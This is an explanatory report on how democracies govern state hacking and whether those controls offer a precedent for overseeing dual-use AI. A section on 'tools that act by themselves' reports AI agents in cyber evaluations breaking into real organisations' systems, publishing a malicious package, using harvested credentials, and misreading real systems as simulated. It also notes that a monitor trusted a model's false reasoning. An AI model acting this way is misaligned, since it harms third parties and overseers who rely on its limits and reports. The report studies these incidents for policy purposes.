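# Governance of State Hacking as a Precedent for Overseeing Dual-Use AI

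## State hacking and the four controls placed on it

State hacking is covert access by a government body to a device or network, without the owner's consent, for investigation or intelligence. Police forces use it to gather evidence against suspects, and intelligence services use it to monitor foreign governments, armed groups and other spies. Democracies that allow it have placed four kinds of control on it: warrants, reviews of whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, bans on buying certain tools, and oversight bodies outside the agencies that do the hacking.

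Much of the demand for state hacking comes from encryption. Investigators with a court order could once listen to calls through the telephone company. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal now encrypt messages end to end, so only the recipient's phone holds the key to unscramble them. Neither the company nor anyone who taps the cable can read them. But the phone must show the recipient the unscrambled message, so whoever controls the phone can read it too. In April 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) acknowledged for the first time that it uses spyware. Its acting director told members of Congress that he had approved such tools because foreign terrorist organisations were exploiting encrypted platforms, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, an NPR report from May 2026.

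### From a software flaw to a file of messages

An operation starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the maker did not intend. For instance, a messaging app might mishandle a malformed picture and run instructions hidden in the image file. The most useful flaws for a hacker are zero-days, which the maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. The name refers to the number of days anyone has had to patch the flaw (The Washington Times, 2017). Researchers can only count zero-days they can observe, so *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of the subject (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), includes only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. Such counts omit any zero-day that an agency holds in reserve and never uses.

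An attacker who knows about a vulnerability in a phone still needs an exploit, which is working code that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. One exploit is rarely enough, because modern phones and browsers run each program in a sealed compartment, or sandbox, to contain the damage if that program fails. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study of the spyware trade for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites the French national cybersecurity agency on how attackers usually get around this. They link several exploits into a chain, each of which defeats one layer of protection, until the surveillance software sits as close as possible to the core of the system.

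Charrier and colleagues describe one such chain, which attackers used against Android phones. It combined flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that draws web pages, in graphics software for Qualcomm chips, and in the driver that connects the graphics chip to the operating system. The flaw in the graphics software let the attackers run code in the browser's separate graphics process. Several chains that became known in 2025 needed three or more vulnerabilities to reach a single objective.

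The exploit chain then goes into an intrusion tool, which is software or a service, built or bought by the state, that is used to gain access of this kind. Commercial spyware is an intrusion tool that a company sells, usually to governments, and that takes data from a device remotely. Three products appear often in the public record: Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group; Predator, from the Intellexa group of companies; and Graphite, from Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel and now under American ownership. Depending on the contract, the seller may also supply internet servers, technical support and training for the officers who will run the system.

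The operator must next gain access to the phone. Some tools need the target to open a link, but others, such as Graphite, can break in without the user clicking anything or noticing, according to Michigan Public. Once inside, the operator can copy stored files and intercept new messages. The definition of intrusion products used by Roberts and colleagues also includes the ability to alter and delete content. Pegasus can turn the phone into a recording device. These tools can collect much more than a wiretap on a telephone line, which picks up calls only from the day it begins. A phone may hold ten years of photographs, locations and messages, including those sent by everyone who wrote to its owner.

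The last stage is analysis, in which the agency turns the collected data into evidence or intelligence. For a long time, officers did this by reading messages and listening to recordings, with the help of keyword searches. Agencies can now also use automated analysis, in which software searches, sorts, summarises or draws inferences from the data, whether or not a person reads it afterwards.

### Where each control sits

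The same tools can read a drug trafficker's messages or a journalist's, and governments have used them for both. Researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of activists and journalists, including people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the *Washington Post* contributor who was murdered in 2018. The problem also occurs in democracies. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes disclosures in Greece that government operators had used Predator against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and against Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader and member of the European Parliament. Each of the four controls applies at a different point in a hacking operation.

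The earliest control is the equities review, which governs a single flaw. When a government body learns of a vulnerability unknown to the product's maker, officials weigh keeping it secret against having it fixed for everyone who uses the product. They can do this before anyone has a target in mind, and the decision then applies to every later case in which the flaw might have been useful. The US version is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The public first learned which agencies take part and what criteria they apply when the White House published the charter in November 2017. The Washington Times reported that the release followed growing concern about government hoarding of exploits, after agencies had lost control of classified hacking tools that others then used in large-scale attacks.

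A procurement ban covers a vendor, a product or a class of products, and it applies when an agency buys. A president, minister or legislature makes the rule in advance, and the agency must check a purchase against it before signing the contract. The best-known example is *Executive Order 14093*, which President Joe Biden issued in March 2023. According to Michigan Public, the order prohibits federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. Agencies may still buy spyware that passes this test, and ICE says that its own use complies with the order. A procurement ban does not cover tools that the state writes itself.

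Investigators usually have both a tool and a suspect by the time they seek a warrant. A warrant authorises a stated intrusion against a stated target. A judge usually approves it, and investigators must have it before they break in. In the United States, the requirement rests on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Maria Villegas Bravo of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told NPR that the amendment requires ICE agents to get a warrant before they use spyware on a phone, but that outsiders cannot tell whether they do. The department that runs ICE replied that its methods comply with the Constitution, including the Fourth Amendment.

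An oversight body governs the institution from outside the operating agency by authorising, inspecting or investigating intrusions. Its members may be judges, legislators or specially appointed inspectors. Some of these bodies approve operations beforehand. Others review them afterwards by reading case files, auditing a tool's logs or looking into complaints, and their remit can cover every stage from the purchase of an exploit to the deletion of the data. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that some spyware customers sit within governments with a degree of oversight, but that many operate without any clear oversight. In *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he links the abuses that researchers have uncovered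 to this growing list of customers.

None of the four controls deals specifically with the analysis stage. Limits on what officers may do with the data come from warrant conditions, later inspection, general data protection law, or proportionality, the legal requirement that an intrusion do no more harm to rights than its purpose justifies.

### How far the practice has spread

In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, estimated that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. In April 2026 it estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools that could threaten British devices and systems, according to Michigan Public. The two estimates give only a rough idea of growth, because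 the first covers countries that bought spyware and the second covers countries with access to intrusion tools. Michael Casey, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, had earlier said that "nearly 100" nations had bought advanced spyware for phones and were using it, though Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the exact number is probably classified. Casey added that criminal groups could now get the technology too.

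Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They could link only 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. According to SecurityWeek, 18 of those were linked to commercial surveillance vendors (three only "likely"), 15 to state espionage groups (three also less certain) and nine to financially motivated groups. It was the first year since Google began tracking that more zero-days were linked to vendors than to state groups. Because the vendors sell mostly to governments, this looks more like states shifting from building exploits to buying them than states hacking less. The counts include only exploitation that somebody detected and disclosed, and part of the rise in mobile zero-days, from 9 to 15 in a year, came from researchers recovering whole exploit chains where they had previously found fragments.

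Outsiders know the supply chain behind spyware vendors mainly from leaks, court records and company registries. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an earlier report in the same Atlantic Council series, identified 561 entities in 46 countries that had some part in the spyware market between 1992 and 2024. They include vendors, investors, suppliers, holding companies and individuals, and the report presents them as a sample of the market. Israel, India and Italy have a disproportionate share. The report lists frequent name changes and moves between jurisdictions as defining features of the trade. The number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31 in one year, making the United States the largest source of investors.

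This market transfers skills as well as money. Scott-Railton told the committee that many spyware developers are veterans of American allies' intelligence services, and that their customers include governments that can afford espionage tools but may lack the engineers to build them.

Brokers and resellers connect the parties. A broker buys a vulnerability or a piece of an exploit from the researcher who found it and sells it on, sometimes to another broker. A reseller takes a finished product, adds training and support, perhaps renames it, and finds a buyer the vendor could not reach or would rather not deal with publicly. Roberts and colleagues interviewed people in the trade in late 2025 and collected cases. In 2018 Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel, acquired Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers based in Hungary and Thailand. In Mexico ten intermediaries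 sold Pegasus to government buyers under contracts vague enough to conceal the product and its maker.

Annabel W, a team leader at the UK's NCSC, reported in the 2024 post *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall* the agency's judgement that rising demand and a permissive environment would "almost certainly" expand the commercial intrusion sector over the following five years. The post marked the launch of the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on commercial intrusion tools. The initiative produced a code of practice for states in 2025 and guidelines for industry in November 2026, which the United States joined in backing. The voluntary guidelines recommend, among other things, that companies comply with export controls, assess risks and monitor who can use their products. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through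 international Pall Mall Process*, reports that civil society groups had pressed for stronger measures, including mandatory technical kill switches.

### Why the history comes up in debates about AI

People who ask how a democracy could oversee advanced AI look to state hacking because the two raise similar problems. Intrusion tools, like many abilities of AI models, are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Private companies sell both technologies, and governments want to use them while also writing the rules for them. Annabel W describes how hard it is to assess intent when the developer or seller is one or more steps removed from the attack and the product may have legitimate uses, a difficulty that AI regulators also face. Hacking has the longer record of oversight, with courts, review boards, purchasing rules and inspectors in place for years. The two subjects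 have also begun to overlap. The effect of AI was a key topic at the Pall Mall meetings of November 2026, according to Starks. That same month Richard Horne, who runs the UK's NCSC, prepared a warning that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that software makers are also finding and fixing far more flaws, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

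## How far AI capabilities resemble intrusion tools

"Dual-use" has at least three senses, and how strong the comparison between state hacking and AI looks depends on which one a writer means. In export law, it refers to things with both civil and military uses, such as a laser that can go into a factory or a weapon. In computer security, it refers to techniques that serve both defence and attack, since a team testing its own company's network uses the same methods as an intruder. AI policy usually uses the term most broadly, for anything that can bring benefit or harm of any kind, whether the harm is a biological weapon or a network intrusion.

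Intrusion tools fit these senses unevenly. Commercial spyware has almost no ordinary civil market, since few private people have a lawful reason to secretly read a stranger's phone. In joint comments to the US Commerce Department, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its co-signatories called such products "single-use surveillance technologies" to distinguish them from research and testing tools (EFF, 2015). Whether a use of Pegasus spyware is legitimate depends on the target and on who authorised it. Exploits fit the contrast between defence and attack much better, because a researcher can send one to a software maker to prove that a flaw is real.

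A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, is dual-use in all three senses, and most of what people do with it has nothing to do with security. Its helpful and harmful uses often draw on different abilities, so a developer can try to block some and leave the rest. A spyware vendor cannot do this, because the contested function is the whole product. But a model's helpful and harmful uses cannot be separated this way when the task is finding software flaws, because both repair and attack begin with that step. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models made by the AI company Anthropic, reportedly after researchers found a way around their safeguards. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs (2026) that the supposed bypass consisted of asking a model to read a codebase and identify flaws, which developers do every day.

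### What counted as intrusion software

Lawmakers faced this problem with hacking tools first. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member then controls under its own export law. In 2013 the group added entries based on a new term, "intrusion software". The drafters wanted to curb exports of products such as FinFisher, spyware that its maker marketed to secret police agencies, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. They needed a definition that covered FinFisher but not most computer security work.

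The export controls defined intrusion software as software built or altered to escape monitoring tools or get past a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal path so that outside instructions can run. The controls covered systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The campaign group Privacy International defended this wording in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, arguing that it targeted the software that creates, delivers and instructs malware, and not the malware that infects a device.

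Security researchers thought both steps had failed. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"...*, argued that the definition described basic programming operations. Their example was Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites another program's code in memory. Developers use it to study and modify software, and malware authors also use it. The Wassenaar text exempted debuggers, the tools programmers use to find errors, but a debugger is a finished product, and the component inside it that diverts a running program might lose the exemption if distributed alone.

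Bratus and colleagues' complaint about "generation" has become especially relevant. Some programs search software for bugs and then write working exploits for the ones they find, which proves that a bug is dangerous and helps developers decide what to fix first. The 2013 entry controlled programs that wrote exploits but not exploits written by hand. They objected that the whole field advances through automation. Automatic exploit generation was a young research area in 2014, and the term now also fairly describes what a frontier model does when a security team asks it to confirm a bug.

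The American attempt to adopt the entry went badly. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2015). The notice discussed penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a client's systems with permission, and counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as technology for developing intrusion software. BIS received almost 300 comments. *Information Security Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) reports that commenters found the entries too broad and technically inaccurate, and warned that the controls could cripple legitimate research. Microsoft called the definition of intrusion software the primary challenge of the control. The United States gave up on amending its proposal and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

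The December 2017 revision kept the disputed definition but narrowed the controls around it. It replaced the looser references to operating and communicating with intrusion software with the term "command and control". New notes exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, as well as products limited to ordinary software updates. BIS implemented the revised controls in a US rule in October 2021, eight years after the original entry, and issued a further rule in May 2022.

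The 2021 rule, which followed eight years of argument, depends more on who is buying the software and why than on what the software is. A licence exception lets exporters send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception excludes the most restricted countries, government users in a longer list of countries, and some private buyers. It also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. Bureau of Industry and Security staff expected 170 additional licence applications a year, with a total paperwork cost of $2,520.

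### Two American definitions of a dangerous model

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 2023 introduced the category of "dual-use foundation model". The *Glossary* of NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, gives the definition. The model had to be trained on broad data, be usable in a wide range of contexts, and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model still qualified if it had safeguards that blocked users from these abilities. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

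Trump's own *Executive Order 14409*, signed in June 2026, defined a similar category in a different way. Agencies were to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) was to decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order rules out mandatory licensing. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

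An outsider could apply much of the 2023 definition, but its size threshold becomes outdated as developers get more capability out of smaller models. The 2026 category is tied to the capability that worries officials, but nobody without access to the classified assessments can tell what it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order itself leaves the category undefined.

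### Three products, four definitions

Three products illustrate how the definitions apply: a penetration-testing kit, a bug-finding program, and a general AI model that can write exploits. The export-rule entries below are plain readings of the text, which a regulator might interpret differently.

| | 2013 Wassenaar entry | 2021 US export rule | 2023 AI order | 2026 AI order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
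| Penetration-testing kit | Covered | Often covered, but most exports need no licence | Outside | Outside |
| Bug-finding program | Outside, unless it writes exploits | Outside, unless it writes exploits and is unpublished | Outside | Outside |
| General model that writes exploits | Probably outside | Probably outside | Covered if large and capable enough | Depends on a classified threshold |

Penetration-testing kits fit awkwardly into export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) acknowledges that much of this software is specially designed to deliver and command intrusion software, which is what the new entry covers. Many kits remain under older encryption controls because they encrypt data or crack passwords. The new entries do not control the exploits inside the kits. A tester who runs a kit from a server in the United States to attack a foreign client's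 network, with permission, has exported nothing. The rule therefore controls the movement of kits across borders but hardly restricts their use.

A simple bug-finder feeds malformed data to a program until it crashes. BIS does not control information about the discovery of a vulnerability, so it does not control this tool. If the tool also writes the exploit, however, the word "generation", which the 2017 revision kept, describes it exactly. Published programs are not subject to the regulations, so the developer can release the tool to everyone without a licence but may need one to sell it privately to a foreign ministry.

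The export control entries cover software "specially designed or modified" for intrusion, so they do not cover a general model designed for many uses. A version retrained to write exploits might count as modified. The 2023 AI definition, by contrast, would have covered the large general model but missed a small one trained only to hack.

The government used none of these definitions when it restricted general models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view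 of remote software in three advisory opinions and in its answer about the tester with an American server. Anthropic said it could not separate out foreign users at short notice and switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners for one of the models, Mythos 5.

### The argument from precedent

Anyone who wants to learn about AI oversight from the history of state hacking needs an argument along these lines:

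1. Intrusion tools and frontier models share the features that matter for control.
2. Those features explain how the controls on state hacking have fared.
3. Controls on AI will therefore fare in much the same way.

Few authors make this argument directly. Congressional Research Service analysts come close in one sentence comparing covered frontier models with the sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar lists. Others borrow particular rules from intelligence law without defending the general comparison.

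The argument can hold even if AI and intrusion tools differ in some ways. If AI lacks a feature of intrusion tools, the prediction is weaker only for the controls whose record depended on that feature. For instance, if purchase bans gave way because agencies badly wanted intrusion tools, the prediction for similar bans on AI depends on whether agencies want AI as badly. The first premise can be tested now, while testing the second requires the record of each control.

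AI capabilities most closely resemble intrusion tools in the demand for them from states. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* says that the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies to bring AI into its classified systems, and cites reporting that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products across the federal government. Krell told ClearanceJobs that the NSA carved out an exemption to keep Mythos because no alternative matched it for finding vulnerabilities. This is one outside expert's account, but if it is right, the government has made an exception to its own ban for a tool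 it found useful.

AI models resemble intrusion tools only partly in their need for secrecy. A zero-day loses much of its value when the software's maker learns of it, so an agency that wants to keep using one has to hide it. A model works just as well when it is widely known. Outsiders can test its public version but can rarely test a working copy of commercial spyware. The state still hides the classified networks where agencies run models, the benchmark that sorts them, and sometimes the rules themselves. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to infer the legal basis of the June letter, because the government had not published it.

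Using an exploit exposes it to the target, who may copy and reuse it or report it to the maker, and a patch then ends most of its value. Patching a flaw does not remove an AI model's ability to find the next one. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, anyone can keep a copy, and NTIA notes that users can strip out superficial safeguards. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can cut off every customer at once, as Anthropic did in June. That allows stronger control than governments have had over exploits, although it may not delay the spread of similar capabilities for long. The commentator Matthew Rosenquist, in *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted*, judged that OpenAI and Chinese firms were only weeks behind.

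AI developers, like spyware vendors, are private companies, but spyware vendors sell mostly to governments, while AI developers sell to the public and watch for abuse on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking and surveillance operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is much less certain that a company would act the same way against its own government. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, doubts that AI companies will restrain national security agencies, since the companies are pressing those agencies to adopt AI.

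The human labour needed for each use may be the most underrated difference. Just Security explained that the 2013 drafters could distinguish spyware from a lone exploit partly because spyware took a relatively large amount of human time. The need for skilled labour also limits how many people an agency can hack, which gives some protection to people whom no law protects. AI removes part of that limit. *AI-Cyber Operations* cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a group linked to China had used its Claude models for an espionage operation with minimal human input. A control that relies on somebody examining each case would face many more cases, so in this respect the record of state hacking may make AI oversight look easier than it will be.

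### Tools that act by themselves

An ordinary intrusion tool goes where its operator sends it. Self-spreading malware has often infected systems beyond its intended targets, but it follows fixed instructions. An AI agent can work out its own route, and in 2026 several did so in ways their developers had not intended.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each test gave a model a fictional target and a piece of secret information to retrieve. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. A system installed the package, and the model used credentials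 from that system to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic found that the models' reasoning was biased, in that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were reckless, in that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Throughout the worst incident, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers then restarted the model from points in the transcript with added evidence that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified a company as real but treated it as a permitted target, partly because it had the same name as the fictional company. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

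Anthropic was judging its own product, and its view had already changed once. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the events as closer to operational failures. In September the company said it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It has also signed an agreement with METR, an outside evaluation group, for an independent investigation. A single faulty test setup does not explain all the incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

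These events also make one of the official definitions outdated. A footnote in the NTIA glossary called the evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk, partly because AI agents could not carry out complex tasks independently. Agents can now do so, but the models in Anthropic's four cases went beyond the limits of the exercise while still working on it. They did not deceive anyone in order to escape, which was the danger the 2023 order described.

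This seriously weakens the argument from precedent. An overseer of state hacking has to check whether officers stayed within their authority, but an AI agent may widen an operation by itself even when they did. Newer models do better but still have this problem. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict real-world behaviour.

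### Secrecy on top of opacity

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has made the best-known case that AI will worsen oversight of secret government activity. *The Double Black Box*, her Just Security essay ahead of her 2025 book of the same name, describes national security decision-making as already a black box. Classification hides decisions from the public, Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to examine them closely, and courts largely defer to the executive. AI puts a second black box inside the first, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell why a system reached its recommendation.

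Secrecy and opacity compound each other because each weakens the usual remedy for the other. Legislators with security clearance can ask an official to explain a secret decision, but that helps less if the official was following a system nobody can explain. Outside experts can test an opaque system, but not if it is classified. *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book published by the Miller Center, adds that power shifts from lawyers to the engineers who build the system, and that responsibility for errors becomes harder to assign. In one of Deeks's examples, which involved no AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Deeks expects such mistakes to become common once agencies use neural networks.

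The surveillance example is good evidence because it shows technical complexity defeating oversight even when the people involved could in principle have explained their tools. The claim about opacity needs some qualification, since Anthropic's researchers could rerun a model from the middle of an operation with different evidence, which no inspector can do with an intelligence officer. But they needed the transcripts and the model, and they still could not determine why it behaved as it did. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable record. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. An oversight body could therefore examine part of the inner box if the agency keeps full logs and lets inspectors run their own tests.

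Deeks proposes remedies from existing intelligence law, including a statute for high-risk AI modelled on the one for covert action and reports to Congress like those for offensive cyber operations. Reviewing the book, Patel raises the strongest objection to the comparison with state hacking, which is that such reporting rules depend on separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run continuously in the background.

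The objection applies to all four controls on state hacking, because each covers something specific: a flaw, a product or vendor, a target, or the file on an operation. A general model has no such obvious point of control. One contract may cover thousands of unrelated uses, and a restriction meant for hackers also affects everyone else. One of the parties that went to court after the June letter was a legal technology company that had been using Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, according to Mayer Brown.

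But the objection is weaker when the state uses AI to hack. There is still a device, an owner and a moment of entry, so a judge or an inspector has something definite to examine, even if the software chose the route. The objection is much stronger when agencies use a model to sort intelligence or advise officials all day. State hacking is therefore a better precedent for AI that breaks into systems than for AI in general. It can still provide evidence on the wider question of how governments behave when they want a powerful tool and when secrecy makes their use of it hard to check.

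## Warrants and what a judge can and cannot check

A hacking warrant has six main parts: a target, a purpose, a case for necessity, a method, a duration and rules for handling the data. Suppose detectives want to read the phone of a man they suspect of importing cocaine. The target is the man, the phone or both, and the purpose is to find evidence of that crime. To show necessity, the detectives explain why a less intrusive step, such as getting call records from the phone company, would not be enough. The method is what the software will do, such as copy stored messages or switch on the microphone. The duration sets when the hacking must stop. The handling rules cover who may see the material, when officers must delete it, and what happens to messages from people who are not suspects.

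A judge can enforce a warrant's limits only if they are specific. An application to collect "relevant data from devices linked to the suspect" has a target and a purpose, but officers could do almost anything under a warrant granted in those terms.

Hacking warrants overlap with two older kinds. An interception warrant lets the state collect communications on their way from sender to recipient, usually with a phone company's help. A device-search warrant lets officers examine a phone they have seized, and the owner normally knows they have it and can call a lawyer. Hacking can let the state both intercept communications and search a device without the owner knowing. Bulk warrants do not start from a particular suspect. In Britain, only the intelligence agencies can obtain a bulk hacking warrant, and it must be aimed mainly at people overseas. The agency may then collect data from many devices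 and decide afterwards what to examine.

Whether a court classes police access to messages as interception or hacking can decide a criminal trial. British prosecutors generally cannot use intercepted calls or messages as evidence, but they can use material from a hacked phone. In 2021 defendants in the EncroChat cases, which concerned an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals, argued that police had intercepted their messages. The Court of Appeal held that police had taken the messages from storage on the handsets, so a hacking warrant was the correct one and juries could see the messages.

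### The double lock

Britain requires two approvals for most hacking of this kind, an arrangement known as the double lock. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, traces it to two reviews in 2015. Anderson's own review had recommended that independent judges authorise warrants, and a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, built on this by proposing that a judge approve the decision as well as a minister. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 adopted the idea. It calls hacking "equipment interference", and the process for a targeted warrant runs as follows:

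1. An officer writes an application that describes the type of equipment, the planned conduct, and why the operation is necessary and proportionate.
2. For an intelligence agency, a minister decides whether to issue the warrant. For a police force, the chief constable or an equivalent senior officer decides.
3. A Judicial Commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, reviews the first decision-maker's conclusions on necessity and proportionality.
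4. If the commissioner approves, the hacking can begin. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the applicant can ask the head of the system, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to reconsider.
5. The warrant lasts up to six months, and a renewal needs both approvals again.

The third step has caused the most argument. The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles that courts use in judicial review. In their weakest form, these principles require only that a reasonable official could have made the decision. In 2018 guidance, the commissioners said they would not limit themselves to that test because it would not provide an independent safeguard. They still review someone else's decision using written documents, and do not gather their own evidence.

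In urgent cases, officers can start hacking after the first approval alone. A commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to give the second. If the commissioner refuses, the hacking must stop as far as practicable, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it took.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) publishes yearly counts of these decisions. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives these figures for hacking and interception:

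| Type of warrant, 2024 | Considered by a commissioner | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted hacking | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
| Bulk hacking | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Examination of bulk-hacked data about a person in Britain | 105 | 105 | 0 |

Commissioners refused about one in 380 targeted hacking applications, but hacking still accounted for eight of the 13 refusals across all the powers they oversee. Nearly a fifth of the approved hacking warrants (565) were urgent, so officers could begin before a judge had seen the papers. Another 339 carried a risk of picking up confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients, and 17 were meant to obtain such material.

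### What American judges require

In the United States, criminal investigators who want to search a computer remotely normally apply to a federal magistrate judge for a warrant. The Fourth Amendment sets two main conditions. Investigators must show probable cause, meaning sworn facts that establish a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also be particular, describing the place to search and the things to seize closely enough that officers do not choose for themselves.

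Both conditions were written for houses and papers. A laptop that investigators know only by an email account, and that could be in any country, is harder to describe as a particular place than "the desk in the back office of 12 Mill Street." The list of things to seize also limits a search less when officers are searching a phone, because they may have to open thousands of files to find the few named in the warrant.

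If the software will capture messages as they travel, investigators must also meet the stricter requirements of Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, the 1968 federal wiretap law. They must show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. Title III limits which crimes can justify an order, though any federal felony is enough for text messages. An order lasts at most 30 days before renewal, and officers must minimise their collection of irrelevant conversations. After the surveillance ends, the judge must ensure that the people named in the order are notified, although a court can postpone the notice.

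Whether investigators need an ordinary search warrant or a Title III wiretap order can depend on a setting in the software. In 1999 FBI agents put a keystroke recorder on the computer of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected mobster, to learn the password to an encrypted file. They had an ordinary search warrant but no Title III order. The FBI told the court that it had configured the recorder not to log keystrokes while the modem was connected, so that it would not capture communications in transit. The judge accepted this in 2001. Modern spyware can copy old and new messages in the same operation, so a judge who does not ask what the tool will do may apply the wrong law.

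American courts must report every Title III order for an annual public count. No statute requires the same for remote computer searches, so the British refusal rate has no American equivalent. An Australian figure offers a loose comparison. The Department of Home Affairs' annual report *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* records 743 warrants in 2024–25 for surveillance devices such as bugs and trackers, and no refusals.

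### Many devices, one warrant

A warrant works best when it covers one suspect and one phone. In February 2015 the FBI wanted to search the computers of many people it could not identify. It had seized a server that hosted Playpen, a site for sharing images of child sexual abuse, whose users hid their locations with the anonymity network Tor. Agents kept the site running for about two weeks from a facility in Virginia. A magistrate judge there signed a single warrant that let them send code to the computer of anyone who logged in. The code made the computer send back its real internet address and a few other identifying details. The operation reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries.

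Defendants argued that a warrant for thousands of unnamed people could not be particular. Most courts disagreed, because finding the site and logging in gave strong reason to suspect a user of a crime, and because the code collected only a short list of details. But many judges found that the magistrate had lacked the power to authorise searches outside Virginia. Appeals courts mostly let prosecutors use the evidence anyway, because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. In December 2016, a change to the federal rules let magistrates authorise searches outside their districts where a suspect has used technology to conceal a computer's location.

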